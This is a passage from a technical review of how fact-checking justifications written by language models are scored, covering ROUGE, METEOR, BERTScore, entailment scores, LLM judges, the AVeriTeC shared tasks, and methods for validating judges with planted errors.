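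An AVeriTeC justification therefore relies on evidence that a model can also be given, plus some common sense. For example, an annotator may reason that if 33 percent of a group had been vaccinated by 31 January, 50 percent by 1 February is unlikely. But a model that has to search for evidence may not find the same pages. Schlichtkrull and colleagues checked 20 claims by hand. Google searches based on the claim and on questions from a model returned useful evidence for 9 of them, while the annotators' questions would have found the right evidence for 16.

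Professional fact-checkers also have the advantage of being able to phone people. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) added 1,215 newer claims to the dataset, and fact-checkers had consulted an expert on about 38 percent of these. The expert's answer may appear only in the fact-checker's article, which AVeriTeC's annotators were not allowed to use as evidence.

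Zeng and Gao measured how much easier the task becomes when the model has the fact-checker's article. They trained an existing model to summarise fact-checking articles and tested it on ExClaim. Its ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with the human-written justification on a scale from 0 to 100, was 62 with the article and 47 with retrieved documents. Some of this drop comes from giving the model a kind of input it had not trained on. Still, a score is hard to interpret without knowing whether the model saw the article.

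### Shared words and similar meanings

The oldest scores count the words that the model's justification shares with the human-written reference. Suppose the reference is "Facebook does not pay for shares" and the model writes "Facebook never pays for shares". The words "Facebook", "for" and "shares" match exactly. That is 3 of the 5 generated words (precision 0.60) and 3 of the 6 reference words (recall 0.50), so ROUGE-1, reported as an F1 score, is 0.55. Other scores count matching sequences of words or accept inexact matches.

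| Score | What it counts | This pair |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Single words | 0.55 |
| ROUGE-2 | Pairs of adjacent words | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L | The longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed | 0.55 |
| BLEU | Runs of one to four words, as a share of the generated text, with a penalty for short texts | 0 |
| METEOR | Single words, including matching stems and synonyms, with most of the weight on recall and a deduction for scattered matches | 0.64 |

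METEOR is highest because it matches "pays" with "pay". BLEU is zero because the sentences share no three-word sequence. Both metrics were designed for machine translation, where a correct output is usually fairly close to the reference.

BERTScore compares words by their embeddings rather than requiring exact matches. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents what a word means in its context. BERTScore matches each generated word to the reference word with the most similar embedding, then averages these similarities to get precision. It does the same for each reference word to get recall, then combines the two into an F1 score. This means "never" can get credit for being similar to "not". But words on the same topic also have similar embeddings, so raw BERTScores tend to cluster near the top of the scale.

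A model can improve on all of these scores by learning to write like the people who wrote the references. In Zarharan and colleagues' tests on PUBHEALTH, GPT-4 without worked examples scored 25 on ROUGE-1 and 16 on ROUGE-L. Vicuna-13B, a much smaller model that they had fine-tuned on PUBHEALTH's own explanations, scored 36 and 27. Some of that gain probably comes just from imitating the journalists' phrasing and typical length.

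### Entailment in both directions

Entailment scores compare what the texts assert. Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Ev2R*, give a simple version. They developed it for scoring evidence, but it works the same way for justifications. A language model splits both texts into single statements and checks each one against the other text:

- precision = generated statements that the reference supports / all generated statements
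- recall = reference statements that the generated text supports / all reference statements

Here is a fuller version of the example about a supplement that supposedly shortens colds.

| Generated statement | Does the reference support it? |
|---|---|
| A small trial found shorter colds. | Yes |
| A second small trial found the same. | Yes |
| The manufacturer paid for both trials. | Yes |
| Its advertisements rely on these trials. | Yes |
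| Most doctors recommend the supplement. | No |

| Reference statement | Does the generated text cover it? |
|---|---|
| Two small trials found shorter colds. | Yes |
| The manufacturer paid for both. | Yes |
| The advertisements rely on these two trials. | Yes |
| A much larger trial found no effect. | No |
| The larger trial compared the supplement with a placebo. | No |
| The supplement is safe at the usual dose. | No |

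The reference supports 4 of the 5 generated statements, so precision is 0.80. The generated text covers 3 of the 6 reference statements, so recall is 0.50. F1 is 2 × 0.80 × 0.50 / 1.30, or about 0.62.

Recall is low partly because the justification omits the large trial. But the formula weights every statement equally, so omitting that the supplement is safe lowers recall just as much. The list of missed statements is therefore more useful to a developer than the score.

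Zeng and Gao's version, SummaCC, scores whole sentences with a natural language inference model. It compares the entire reference with each generated sentence to measure consistency, and the entire generated text with each reference sentence to measure coverage. It then adds the two scores instead of taking their F1, which makes it more lenient towards texts that do well on only one of them. With the numbers above, the sum would be 1.30. A justification with perfect precision and a recall of only 0.30 would also get 1.30, although its F1 would be 0.46.

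### Language models that grade against a reference

An LLM judge can also read both texts and grade the justification. *CO-FACTCHECKER* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) used Prometheus-2, an open model fine-tuned to grade texts by criteria the user supplies, to grade the correctness of explanations from 1 to 5. An explanation gets a 5 if it is correct and puts the claim into context as the reference does, and a 3 if it is partly correct but misses some of the reference's context. Errors and omissions both lower the grade, so a reader can't tell from the grade alone which of them a justification contains.

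G-Eval, a method from 2023, has a language model write out the steps for judging a criterion and then follow them. The final score is the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model gives a 4 a probability of 60 percent and a 5 a probability of 40 percent, the score is 4.4. G-Eval can work without a reference, but the user can add one to the prompt.

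### From JustiLM to Co-FactChecker

Zeng and Gao built ExClaim because earlier systems mostly wrote justifications by summarising a fact-checker's finished article, which doesn't exist for a new claim. Their system, JustiLM, searches about 958,000 short chunks of text from documents that fact-checkers had cited. It extends Atlas, a model with about 3 billion parameters that retrieves documents and writes from them. They trained JustiLM on 30 claims and used the fact-checkers' articles only during training. The table shows results on ExClaim's test claims for the JustiLM variant with the highest ROUGE scores.

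| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | SummaCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 31.9 | 17.8 | 25.6 | 13.8 |
| JustiLM | 36.7 | 19.2 | 28.4 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4 with keyword search | 39.7 | 17.1 | 26.2 | 25.0 |

JustiLM clearly writes more like a fact-checker than Atlas does, but it is much less clear that it conveys more of what the fact-checker said, because its one-point lead on SummaCC is about as large as the variation between training runs. GPT-4 shared fewer long word sequences with the references but was far ahead on SummaCC, which is the more relevant of these scores for judging content. A comparison based only on ROUGE-L would have put JustiLM first.

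Researchers still report the older scores. Sahnan and colleagues used ROUGE-L and BERTScore to evaluate Co-FactChecker, a system in which an expert comments on a model's written reasoning. An editing model revises the reasoning based on those comments, and the verifier continues from the edited text. These are their results on ExClaim, where the Prometheus-2 grades come from a sample of 300 claims.

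| System | Verdict F1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Prometheus-2 correctness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.86 | 4.08 |
| Verifier with feedback by chat | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 4.14 |
| Co-FactChecker | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 4.25 |

The verdicts improved substantially, but the explanation scores hardly changed. Even the small gains are hard to credit to the system, because the "expert" in this experiment was GPT-4o-mini with access to the reference fact-check. Its feedback could have passed on content from the reference that was used to score the explanations.

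ROUGE-L can also fall while verdicts improve. When Sahnan and colleagues replaced the verifier's 32-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one, its verdict F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.26, but ROUGE-L fell from 0.21 to 0.16 and BERTScore from 0.86 to 0.83. JustiLM's ROUGE-L of 0.28 is higher than Co-FactChecker's on the same test claims, but this is probably due more to JustiLM's training on 30 references than to any decline in the quality of justifications since 2024.

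Sahnan and colleagues also report an "EntailmentScore", which rose from 0.26 to 0.36. It compares the model's written reasoning, not its explanation, with the full fact-checking article.

### How the AVeriTeC competitions use references

AVeriTeC's designers wanted to stop systems from earning credit for a correct verdict based on poor evidence. Their scoring, as published in 2023, therefore compares the evidence with a reference before it considers anything else:

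1. Calculate METEOR between each generated question-and-answer pair (up to ten of them) and each reference pair.
2. Match generated pairs to reference pairs one to one so that the total is as high as possible, then divide the total by the number of reference pairs.
3. If the result is below 0.25, give both the verdict and the justification a zero. Otherwise, mark the verdict right or wrong and score the justification by its METEOR against the reference justification.

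Suppose a claim has three reference pairs and a system submits two, which match with scores of 0.5 and 0.4. The evidence score is (0.5 + 0.4 + 0) / 3 = 0.30, which meets the cut-off, so the verdict and justification count. The designers' baseline system averaged 0.28 for its justifications when given the reference evidence, and 0.07 when it had to search for evidence. Most of the drop is probably from claims whose evidence scored below the cut-off.

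People also struggle to reach the cut-off. When a second set of annotators wrote questions and answers for 100 of the claims, their work scored only 0.22 on average against the first set's. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that low scores between annotators often came from differences in sources or wording. Their baseline system's low scores were much more often due to wrong evidence.

The dataset became the basis of a competition, which did not require justifications in 2024. The organisers had participants rate 278 sets of evidence by hand. The METEOR-based score had a correlation of 0.005 with their ratings of how well a submission covered the reference evidence. Submitting the same question twice could raise the score slightly.

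In 2025 the competition switched to the recall part of Ev2R, as *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) describes. A team from the previous year then rose from third place to first without any major change to its system, which *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) attributes partly to the new scoring. The competition had also begun to allow only open models and to limit systems to one minute per claim. Outside the competition, *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (2025) still uses the older approach of comparing evidence with AVeriTeC's references by METEOR and BERTScore.

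The complete Ev2R score has a second component, because good evidence can differ from the reference. One annotator might use the country's rank in Africa to show how much South Africans drink, while another might use litres per person. Akhtar and colleagues therefore trained a small model to predict the verdict from a claim and its evidence. The final score is the average of the entailment F1 and the probability the model assigns to the correct verdict. If the F1 is 0.62 and the probability is 0.90, the Ev2R score is 0.76.

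The table compares Ev2R with older scores on the 278 rated sets of evidence. It gives each score's correlation with human judgments of whether the evidence leads to the same verdict as the reference evidence, and of how much of the reference evidence it covers.

| Score | Same verdict | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| BLEU | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| METEOR | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| METEOR with one-to-one matching | −0.03 | 0.01 |
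| Ev2R with GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Ev2R is clearly better, but much of its advantage on verdicts comes from the component that doesn't use the reference evidence. That component alone had a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.31 for recall alone, the measure the 2025 competition adopted.

Justifications returned in the 2026 competition, which covers claims that combine text with images. In *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) score them with Ev2R against human-written references. They chose Ev2R over ROUGE partly for its "strong alignment with human judgments". That description seems generous given correlations of 0.3 to 0.5, which Akhtar and colleagues measured on evidence, not on justifications. The justification score is supplementary. The main ranking depends on the verdict and on whether the evidence recall reaches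 0.3, so a team could win with poor justifications.

### Finding what a justification left out

Reference-based scores are popular largely because they are quick and inexpensive to compute. Zarharan and colleagues needed around 250 hours for 572 human assessments of explanations, or about 26 minutes each. ROUGE can score thousands of explanations in seconds and gives the same result every time. Once the references exist, a developer can rerun the same test after every change to a verifier. A score that depends on a language model costs more and can change when a company updates the model. Cao and colleagues replaced Google's Gemini with the open model Gemma-3-27B as their grader to make the results easier to reproduce.

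Statement-level recall is also good at detecting missing content specifically. Akhtar and colleagues tested this by altering sets of evidence in controlled ways. Ev2R's recall fell by about 60 percent when they removed a significant part of the evidence, by 11 percent when they substituted synonyms, and hardly at all when they repeated sentences. ROUGE fell by 53, 37 and 47 percent in the same three tests, so a low ROUGE score might mean that something important is missing or only that the text repeats itself.

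In one of Zeng and Gao's examples, Atlas's justification omits the fact that decided the verdict. The Wisconsin politician Kathleen Falk said that women facing pay discrimination couldn't "do something about it" under a Republican bill. PolitiFact rated this false because the bill would remove only one of four legal options. Atlas wrote that the bill simply made it harder to file lawsuits, and it repeated Falk's claim three times without mentioning the remaining options. GPT-4 and JustiLM both included them. Zeng and Gao noticed the omission by reading the texts, but a statement-by-statement comparison with the reference should flag it automatically, because nothing in Atlas's version supports the statement that three options would remain.

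## When a human reference gives the wrong score

Scoring against a human reference can give a false justification a high score because it repeats the reference's words, or a correct one a low score because it uses other words. For example, we can compare the seven-word reference "Facebook does not donate money for shares" with three justifications that a model might write for the Facebook hoax.

| Justification | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-1 |
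|---|---|---|---|
| "Facebook does donate money for shares" (false) | 6/6 | 6/7 | 0.92 |
| "The site pays nothing when users repost photos" (correct, same reason) | 0/8 | 0/7 | 0 |
| "This post is an old scam about a sick child" (correct, different reason) | 0/10 | 0/7 | 0 |

The false sentence lacks only the word "not". Counting pairs of adjacent words hardly helps, since its ROUGE-2 is still 0.73.

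Real outputs contain similar errors. *Learning to Generate and Evaluate Fact-checking Explanations with Transformers* (Feher, Khered and colleagues, 2024) trained models to write short explanations from fact-checking articles. One claim was that only 138,000 immigrants spoke no English at the last UK census. The human reference has this as "not quite correct", because 20,000 of those people were born in the UK. One model wrote: "Correct. 118,000 people born outside the UK spoke no English or Welsh." Ten of its twelve words also occur in the reference, so the explanation gets a ROUGE-1 of about 0.46 despite its wrong verdict, above the model's average of 0.35. Five other versions, which worked from web search results, all averaged between 0.25 and 0.26, yet some gave opposite verdicts on the same claim.

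A justification can also raise its score by repeating the claim. Russo, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2023), in *Benchmarking the Generation of Fact Checking Explanations*, point out that a system could write "It is not true that", add the claim, and get a high ROUGE score without explaining anything. In their set of 6,451 PolitiFact claims, on average 71 percent of a claim's words appear in the reference. The figure falls to 39 percent without the reference's first sentence, which usually restates the claim.

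They also found that scores depend heavily on house style. A model trained on PolitiFact's justifications scored 0.48 on PolitiFact claims. It scored 0.24 when they trained it instead on justifications from the British fact-checker Full Fact, and they attribute the drop to style, not quality. Length alone could explain much of the drop, since Full Fact's justifications average 30 words and PolitiFact's average 114. Even if every word of a 30-word text appeared in a 114-word reference, ROUGE-1 would be only 0.42.

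### What the newer scores repair

Embeddings mainly help with paraphrases. BERTScore can match "pays" with "donate" and "repost" with "shares", so the second justification in the table would no longer get zero. But every word of the false sentence has a near-perfect match in the reference, so it would probably still score highest. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) found BERTScore similarly lenient when testing whether simplified legal sentences kept their meaning. BERTScore had the second-highest correlation with human ratings among the scores compared, but it rated sentences higher than people did in 82 percent of cases.

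An entailment model should reject the false sentence because it contradicts the reference. It should also accept most paraphrases, although a strict model might reject one because "photos" is narrower than "shares". A capable LLM judge should be able to do both.

The sentence about the scam is harder to score. It refutes the claim, but it neither entails the reference nor follows from it, so it gets no credit for entailment in either direction. An LLM judge may accept it if the prompt allows reasons that the reference lacks. A prompt that requires the same context as the reference, like the one used to evaluate Co-FactChecker, would probably lower its score. The CheckThat! 2026 competition measures agreement by two-way entailment with a single human-written article, as Galat and Rizoiu describe, so a valid argument missing from that article can only lower that part of the score.

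| Scoring error | Embeddings | Entailment | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score for a false sentence | Mostly not repaired | Repaired | Usually repaired |
| Low score for a paraphrase | Partly repaired | Mostly repaired | Mostly repaired |
| Low score for a different valid reason | Not repaired | Not repaired | Depends on the prompt |

Fact-checking articles often contain several arguments against a claim. Russo, Menini and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Face the Facts! Evaluating RAG-based Pipelines for Professional Fact-Checking* that a model sometimes used only some of them. Its text then differed from the reference but was still faithful to the article.

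### Comparing a model's reasons with an expert's

Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, measured how often a model's reasons differ from an expert's and are still good. They used 84 false health claims, each of which misrepresents a real study. For every claim, a reviewer at the fact-checking site Health Feedback had explained what was wrong, and one of the researchers extracted that explanation as the reference. The procedure has six steps:

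1. GPT-5, Qwen3-32B and Claude Opus 4.7 each read the claim and the full study, give a verdict and explain it. They do this three times, and the researchers keep one explanation per claim that reaches the expected verdict, "incorrect".
2. GPT-5 converts each explanation, including the expert's, into a *typed reasoning graph*. The graph links the claim to the study's context, its findings, the premises that expose the misuse, and a fallacy from a list of nine. GPT-5 has to copy the text for context, findings and premises word for word from the explanation.
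3. Each graph is split into sub-graphs, one for each type of fallacy.
4. A model's sub-graph counts as human-aligned if it names the same fallacy as one of the expert's and its text is similar enough. Three LLM judges rate the similarity of each part from 0 to 5, and a 3 is enough.
5. The remaining sub-graphs go through a grounding check. GPT-5 writes five questions about each part and answers them once from the part itself and once from the study. A researcher compares the two sets of answers.
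6. The judges rate each grounded sub-graph from 0 to 2 for relevance to the claim and for sufficiency, meaning whether it justifies the verdict. It passes only with a 2 on both.

In one example, about hydroxychloroquine, the expert identified a hasty generalisation, a broad conclusion drawn from too little evidence. The model identified the same fallacy and also objected that the claim left out relevant evidence. The second objection passed all the checks, although the expert had not raised it.

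"Accepted" in the results includes both the human-aligned sub-graphs and those that passed the later checks.

| Model | Sub-graphs | Human-aligned | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 158 | 19.0% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 127 | 10.2% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 11.9% | 86.9% |

A score that required agreement with the expert would have rejected more than 80 percent of each model's sub-graphs, but by these figures, 77 to 85 percent of the rejected sub-graphs were valid. GPT-5's reasoning was human-aligned on 32.1 percent of the 84 claims, Qwen's on 15.5 percent and Claude's on 8.3 percent.

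### How far to trust the accepted figures

The low alignment doesn't mean that models and experts usually disagree. If an expert names one fallacy and a model names the same one plus two others, only a third of the model's sub-graphs are aligned. Fallacy labels are also a matter of judgement. When Ghafoor and colleagues compared the models' choices of fallacy, agreement was only moderate (Cohen's kappa between 0.43 and 0.51, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so some unaligned sub-graphs probably contain the expert's point under another label. But texts that take different stances on the same aspect of a topic still get a 3 on the similarity scale, so some aligned sub-graphs may not agree with the expert.

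The acceptance figures have more serious problems. The three judges are the three models under test, and GPT-5 also built the graphs and wrote the grounding questions. In the last step, the judges were told that the final verdict was "incorrect" and asked to assume that the sub-graph's contents were valid. That step's relevance test excluded only 0.6 to 1.6 percent of each model's sub-graphs.

The grounding check also relied on one researcher, who knew which model had written each explanation. After the first comparison, the researcher re-checked every part that had failed and changed it to a pass if the study did support it. Nobody re-checked the parts that had passed, so the re-check could only raise the scores. The paper describes a shift of 5 to 19 percentage points, but its results show 12.0 points for GPT-5, 13.1 for Claude and 31.5 for Qwen.

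The last column below estimates the accepted share without the re-check, assuming the sub-graphs that passed the first comparison were relevant and sufficient as often as grounded sub-graphs overall.

| Model | Grounded before re-check | Grounded after | Accepted, as published | Accepted without re-check (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.7% | 74.7% | 81.7% | 72% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.6% | 81.1% | 80.3% | 53% |
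| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.0% | 82.1% | 86.9% | 75% |

The estimates are probably too low, since Ghafoor and colleagues report that many of GPT-5's questions were too generic and caused false rejections. But Qwen's result depends on one person's second opinion, and the ranking of the models isn't very reliable. Claude's figure also covers explanations for a smaller and possibly easier set of claims, because Claude called only about 45 percent of the claims incorrect when given the full study.

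The main finding still holds. Even 53 percent is about five times Qwen's aligned share, so a mismatch with the expert is poor evidence that a reason is bad.

The experiment can't show whether the accepted reasons would distinguish false claims from true ones, because it included no true claims. Every study has limitations, so a model could write a grounded, relevant objection even to a claim that represents its study fairly. Adding true claims and hiding the verdict from the judges would test this.

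### More correct verdicts without the study

Ghafoor and colleagues also asked for verdicts without any evidence, and all three models then called more of the claims incorrect than when they could read the study. The columns with evidence show results for the detailed prompt, which did better than a short one in every case.

| Model | No evidence | Full study | Selected passages |
|---|---|---|---|
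| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 74.6% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 73.4% | 77.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 44.6% | 48.0% |

So a correct verdict on these claims isn't evidence that a model used the study. The models may have memorized the debunkings, which are on the public web, or they may tend to reject striking health claims. Since every claim was false, a model that always answered "incorrect" would score 100 percent.

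These figures don't show that the models also decided from memory when they had the study. If anything, the lower figures suggest that having the study changed some verdicts. But the detailed prompt also asked a different question when the study was included, namely whether the claim faithfully represents the study. A model might rate a claim as false in general but a fair report of one weak study. The averages don't show which verdicts changed or why. Finding out requires asking the same question about each claim with and without the study, as tests that remove the evidence do.

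Ghafoor and colleagues tested ten claims from 2025 and 2026 to see whether memorised reviews explained the models' alignment with experts. GPT-5's aligned share was 64.7 percent on these claims, compared with 19.0 percent on the older ones. Claude's share on the new claims was 27.8 percent and Qwen's was 11.8 percent. Memorisation should have produced higher alignment on the older claims, but ten claims are too few for a firm conclusion.

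### Do people prefer justifications that match the reference?

There is less direct evidence than researchers often suggest that ROUGE and BLEU correlate poorly with human ratings of fact-checking explanations. Marinov's bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating Faithfulness of LLM Generated Explanations for Claims* (2025), cites the 2023 benchmark by Russo, Tekiroğlu and Guerini and the work of Feher and colleagues as support for this claim. Russo and colleagues left human evaluation to future work. Feher and colleagues collected human ratings, but they used them to train a new scorer and did not correlate them with ROUGE.

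*e-ViL* (2021) provides the best early measurement, though on a related task. It compared automatic scores with human ratings of 3,566 explanations that models wrote about images. METEOR and BERTScore correlated best with the ratings, but no correlation exceeded 0.293. On the dataset with the most speculative explanations, BLEU and ROUGE had no significant correlation with the ratings. The researchers suggest that this is because such questions have more good explanations. *Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing* (2021) used ROUGE only as a sanity check that its edited explanations scored close to the sentences they came from, and did not require them to score higher.

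For fact-checking itself, the most informative comparison is by Russo, Menini and colleagues. They gave three evaluators 432 pairs of justifications for 72 claims. The justifications came from four sources: the human reference, the language model Llama 2 with no example in its prompt, the same model with one example, and a version trained on the references. Training moved the model's texts closer to the references. But for informativeness, the evaluators largely preferred the two versions that weren't trained on the references, even over the references, and their agreement was high (kappa 0.8). The trained version and the references did better at matching the emotional tone of the claim.

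The researchers think the references lost because Full Fact writes them to accompany an article, so a reader who sees only the short text misses the context. If so, a model trained to match them learns to leave out information that readers want. The study used a 2023 model and didn't calculate a correlation, but it gives a clear case where the text with the higher reference score was less informative.

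More recent correlations, all from outside fact-checking, range from weak to strong:

- *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (2026) examined answers to statistics problems. No traditional score came close to LLM judges in correlation with human ratings.
- *BenGER* (2026) examined 45 solutions to German legal problems. BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR had correlations of 0.70, 0.68 and 0.72 with human grades, while the similarity of sentence embeddings reached only 0.32.
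- *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) examined answers that models wrote from retrieved documents. METEOR did surprisingly well, and the recall score of the evaluation tool RAGChecker did very well. Scores that had no access to the reference answer correlated only weakly with human ratings.

BenGER's correlations are high partly because its graders used a rubric based on the same reference. Legal exam questions also tend to have an expected line of argument. When an expert decides in advance which points an answer must make, overlap with the reference's wording is a fair sign that the answer makes those points. A claim that any one of three independent facts could refute has no such fixed set of points, so it is more like e-ViL's speculative questions.

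Even if similarity to a human reference correlated strongly with raters' scores, it would not necessarily measure whether the evidence supports a justification, since raters may reward one that merely sounds right. Marinov compared four automatic scores of evidence support with similarity to PolitiFact's own justifications on 350 claims, and no correlation exceeded 0.23. These low correlations are weak evidence that similarity fails to measure support, because the automatic scores may be at fault. Some hardly changed when Marinov added unsupported sentences on the same topic.

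### Matching the expert is not process faithfulness

A better score or a better reference can't show how the model reached its verdict. A model that had memorised PolitiFact's article on the Facebook hoax could reproduce the reference almost exactly and get a nearly perfect score without using the passages it cites to reach its verdict. A model that read the passages carefully and relied on the history of the scam could get zero.

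Training models on human references can make their justifications even less consistent with the verdict. Russo, Tekiroğlu and Guerini's models occasionally ended a justification with "we rate this statement as false" when the statement was true, because the phrase was so common in their PolitiFact training texts.

In the method that Ghafoor and colleagues call "process-level evaluation", GPT-5 builds each graph from the words of a model's finished explanation. The graph shows how the written argument fits together, which is useful for judging whether the argument is good. Ghafoor and colleagues also speak of the reasoning path that a model follows, but the graph would look the same if the model wrote the argument after deciding on its verdict.

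### When a reference is still worth using

References still help to catch omissions, and the strong result for RAGChecker's recall fits this. They can also help LLM judges. *RAVEL* (2026) tested how often a judge and human raters preferred the same one of two texts. On complete pieces of writing, they agreed 92 percent of the time when the judge had both a reference and a rubric (a list of grading criteria). Agreement fell to 72 percent without the rubric and to 56 percent without the reference, which is little better than chance. These were general writing tasks, so the size of the effect may be different for justifications.

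One reference is usually enough when a single fact decides the claim, such as a misquoted statistic. It is also enough for comparing two versions of the same verifier, provided that somebody reads the cases where the score changed. *Are Large Language Models Good Fact Checkers* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-3.5's METEOR score on AVeriTeC justifications rose from 0.31 to 0.35 when the prompt included three examples. Reading the cases matters here because the examples may have improved the model's reasoning, or they may only have shown it how the annotators write.

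Using several references helps when a claim has several good refutations, and fact-checking organisations that debunk the same claim can supply them. The usual method scores the justification against each reference and keeps the highest score. Adding a second reference, "The post is an old scam about a sick child", raises the third justification in the opening table from 0 to 0.90, but the false sentence keeps its 0.92 from the first reference. More references improve the scores of valid alternatives but don't catch reversed facts, so they work best with entailment or an LLM judge.

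Taking the best result across the references also makes omissions harder to detect, because a justification only has to cover the facts that one author chose. A sensible compromise is to require only the facts that all the references share.

A rubric can state such choices openly. For the Facebook hoax, it might require that the justification

- says either that Facebook doesn't pay for shares or that the post repeats a known scam,
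- reports nothing about Facebook that the passages don't contain, and
- explains why the reason it gives makes the claim false.

This rubric accepts both correct justifications in the table if they include that explanation, and it rejects the false one. But somebody has to write the rubric, and for a disputed claim that person decides which arguments count. Rubrics are therefore best for a fixed test set that developers will use many times.

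New claims usually have no reference, and some tasks never have one. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) excluded one dataset from its comparisons with references because the dataset had no appropriate reference answers. Without a reference, a developer can check each statement against its passage and ask, as Ghafoor and colleagues did, whether the reasons are relevant and sufficient.

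Another option is to train a scorer on human ratings, as Feher and colleagues did with crowdworkers' ratings of 2,621 explanations. For contradictions and hallucinations, the scorer's agreement with the ratings reached about 0.7 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scorer was only slightly better than simple baselines at predicting how convincing people found an explanation. The ratings were also noisy. All three workers agreed about hallucination in only 12 percent of cases, and ChatGPT broke some of the ties, so the scorer partly learned to agree with ChatGPT.

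## How well automatic judges and human readers detect unfaithful justifications

Developers can rarely check thousands of justifications by hand, so they often use an LLM judge, and the result can depend heavily on which judge they choose. In Xing and colleagues' citation test, the pass rate for the same justifications ranged from 19 to 66 percent, depending on which model checked them.

Judges and human readers see only the finished justification and perhaps the evidence, so they can't test process faithfulness directly. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) still had people label individual reasoning texts as faithful or unfaithful, and it tests LLM judges against those labels. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings of faithfulness applies to these labels. Most other studies measure whether judges and readers notice visible faults, such as a misreported passage, an important omission or support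 for a wrong verdict. From here on, "faulty" describes a justification with such a fault.

### Validating a judge

A developer can validate a judge in four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the verifier's real justifications and have at least two people label each one as sound or faulty.
2. Measure how well the judge agrees with these people and how well they agree with each other.
3. Plant one known error in each of a set of sound justifications and count how many the judge catches.
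4. Run the judge on the unaltered versions and count the false alarms.

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of matching labels, but it can be misleading. If 10 of 100 justifications are faulty, a judge that approves everything will match 90 percent of the human labels. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance given how often each rater uses each label. For the judge that approves everything, both are 0.90, so kappa is 0.

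Correlation can also overstate how closely a judge agrees with people. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) describe a judge that scores every answer about 0.3 points too low, which could have a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of only 0.45. They compared 54 models with three human annotators on 1,994 answers, each with a reference answer. Thirty-six models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators, but only 27 of them agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other (a kappa of about 0.80).

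Even high agreement doesn't show which errors a judge misses, because a sample of real justifications may contain few errors of any one kind. Planting errors of a known kind in sound justifications tests whether the judge catches them. Suppose a sound justification about the cold supplement reads: "Two small trials found shorter colds (passages 1 and 2), but the manufacturer paid for both (passage 3). A trial with 1,200 people did not find any effect (passage 4)."

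| Planted error | Altered text |
|---|---|
| A changed number | "A trial with 12,000 people did not find any effect (passage 4)." |
| A dropped negation | "A trial with 1,200 people did find an effect (passage 4)." |
| An invented source | "A government review found no effect (passage 5)", although there is no passage 5 |
| An omitted caveat | "Two small trials found shorter colds (passages 1 and 2)", with nothing about who paid |

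A simple program can catch the citation of a passage that doesn't exist. The other three errors need a judge, which can catch some types far more often than others, and a single catch rate for all errors would hide this difference. In *ReFACT* (2025), which tests models on false scientific answers, GPT-4o's accuracy at locating errors was 0.66 for negations and 0.47 for swapped names or terms. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 0.69 and 0.13.

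A judge can also flag a faulty text for the wrong reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) therefore counts a catch only if the judge names the planted fault, and it subtracts the false alarms on matched correct answers. Some apparent false alarms point to real errors, though. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) corrected its labels after a review of the false alarms in its test on legal briefs found 17 mistakes in the original briefs, such as wrong page numbers and misspelled case names.

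### What judges catch

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 correct step-by-step solutions to maths problems and had a language model rewrite one middle step in each so that it no longer followed from the steps before. Judges first assessed only the rewritten step, with the earlier steps as context. In a second test, they read the whole solution and had to locate the error.

| Judge | Altered steps caught | Correct steps flagged | Correct whole solutions flagged |
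|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most errors, but it also flagged almost three times as many correct steps as the other two judges. All three judges did much worse on whole solutions than on single steps. They flagged about half of the correct solutions and named the exact altered step in 56 to 68 percent of the altered ones. These solutions had a median of 13 steps, which is longer than most justifications, but the result still favours checking one statement at a time.

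Judges were worst at detecting omissions. Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70 percent of the middle steps and asked judges to rate how complete the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4. With 70 percent deleted, the average score was still about 3. Some of these high scores may be reasonable because a judge can often infer a missing step of algebra, but it can't infer that a justification has left out a large trial.

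In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores fall as errors accumulate. They took 100 questions with long reference answers and made five versions of each answer. The first was a correct paraphrase, and each later version added more errors. For example, an answer about American independence first gives the wrong day and month, then the wrong year, and finally says the colonies broke away from Spanish rule.

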